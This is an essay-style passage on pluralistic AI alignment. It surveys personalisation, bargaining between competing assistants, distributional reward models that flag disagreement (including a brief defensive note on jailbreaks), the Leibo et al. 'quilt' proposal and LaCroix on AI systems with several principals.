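Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to build AI systems that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of model: one that presents a range of reasonable answers, one that adopts a particular outlook on request, and one that gives each answer as often as a given population does. None of these models needs one best answer to every question.

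Personalisation works well when a reply affects only the person who asked for it. If the college adviser knew each student's income, it could tell poorer students about the Pell Grant and give richer ones their essay tips. Nobody would have to decide how to weigh one group against the other. The conflict arose only because the reward model gave both groups the same reply. Much of the apparent disagreement about chatbots probably has the same cause.

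Personalisation works less well when other people bear the consequences. A car that suits its passengers still pollutes everyone's air. A chatbot that adopts its user's outlook might help a stalker find his former partner, unless the developer sets limits that apply even to users who reject them. Personalisation therefore reduces the number of questions that need a common rule, but designers still have to decide which questions those are.

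Giving each person or community a separate AI system has the same limit. Ana, Ben and Cora could each have an assistant that argued only for its owner's preferences, but there would still be only one piece of land. The assistants would have to bargain, and the result would depend on the fallback and on how capable each assistant was, so Ana might get the farm just because she could afford a better one.

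Yudkowsky considered an AI that would give every person their own wish and rejected it as a starting point. The programmers would have to set the rules for how people's wishes interact, and people could not later change those rules by collective decision. This is a good objection to a single, permanent design. Ordinary competing AI systems are easier to correct because governments can change the rules under which they compete, though governments would have to do so collectively.

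### Keeping disagreement visible

A system can also record disagreement instead of averaging conflicting judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each reply rather than one number. They tested the models on comparisons in which some people judged the replies' helpfulness and honesty, while others judged whether the replies refused harmful requests. The models had no information about which standard each person used, but the predicted range widened where the standards conflicted.

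This also helped against some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. When the researchers penalised replies with a wide range of scores, the reward model gave far fewer of the harmful replies the higher score. Developers can therefore make a system safer by identifying where people disagree, without having to resolve the disagreement.

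But the penalty is itself a way of combining views, since it favours replies that nobody strongly dislikes. That seems sensible when a reply explains how to make a weapon. It could be unfair when a minority needs information that a majority finds offensive, because the penalty would tend to withhold it.

If someone only wants to understand the abortion debate, a chatbot can describe the main positions and leave her to judge. Even then, somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include. A system that allocates hospital beds can report that doctors disagree about who should get the last bed, but it can give the bed to only one patient. If it picks one of the doctors' views at random, weighted by how many doctors hold each view, its decisions will reflect their disagreement over many cases, but it will still overrule some of them each time.

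### The polychrome quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets, William Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a common ethics. They say that much work on AI alignment rests on what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary, and recommend treating lasting disagreement as normal. They compare society to a quilt of many colours that people keep sewing together.

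The paper proposes four principles. A system should take its standards of behaviour from the situation it is in, as people do when they speak differently at a funeral and at a party. Communities should be able to adapt systems to their own norms. Those norms should change as people respond to how the systems behave. Authority should be divided among many overlapping institutions, which the paper calls polycentric governance, instead of resting with one developer or government.

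This fits with Gray's modus vivendi and with Velleman's view that norms have local authority. It is also compatible with convergence, because even if everyone would agree after a thousand years of good conversation, they need some way to live together until then. Smaller and more local decisions are also easier to reverse, so a mistake in one community's rules need not spread to every other community.

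The proposal is less successful at showing who should prevail when communities overlap. A Kikuyu woman who opposes circumcision belongs to the community whose norms she rejects. An AI system in a clinic would side with the majority of her community if it followed those norms, and with people outside the community if it followed national law. Institutions can negotiate over which of them has authority, but their power will affect the outcome, as in any bargain. This difficulty does not contradict Leibo and his co-authors, who aim to manage conflict rather than eliminate it, but it means that some of the choices Baum described return as disputes about jurisdiction.

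Travis LaCroix treats those disputes as central in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). LaCroix borrows the economist's idea of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent, and points out that an AI system usually has several. Its developer, its users and the people it affects may want different things, so a system can follow one group's wishes perfectly and still be misaligned for another. On this view, we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and the answer should come from institutions that let people contest how the system works.

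A predictive policing system trained on biased arrest records may send more officers to the neighbourhoods that police already watch most closely. It affects the residents of those neighbourhoods most, but they are the least able to correct it. A right to challenge the system could expose errors in the data and give them some influence over its goals. If residents disagree about whether they want more police, the city still has to decide how many officers to send, and a hearing can change that number but can't give every resident the one they wanted.
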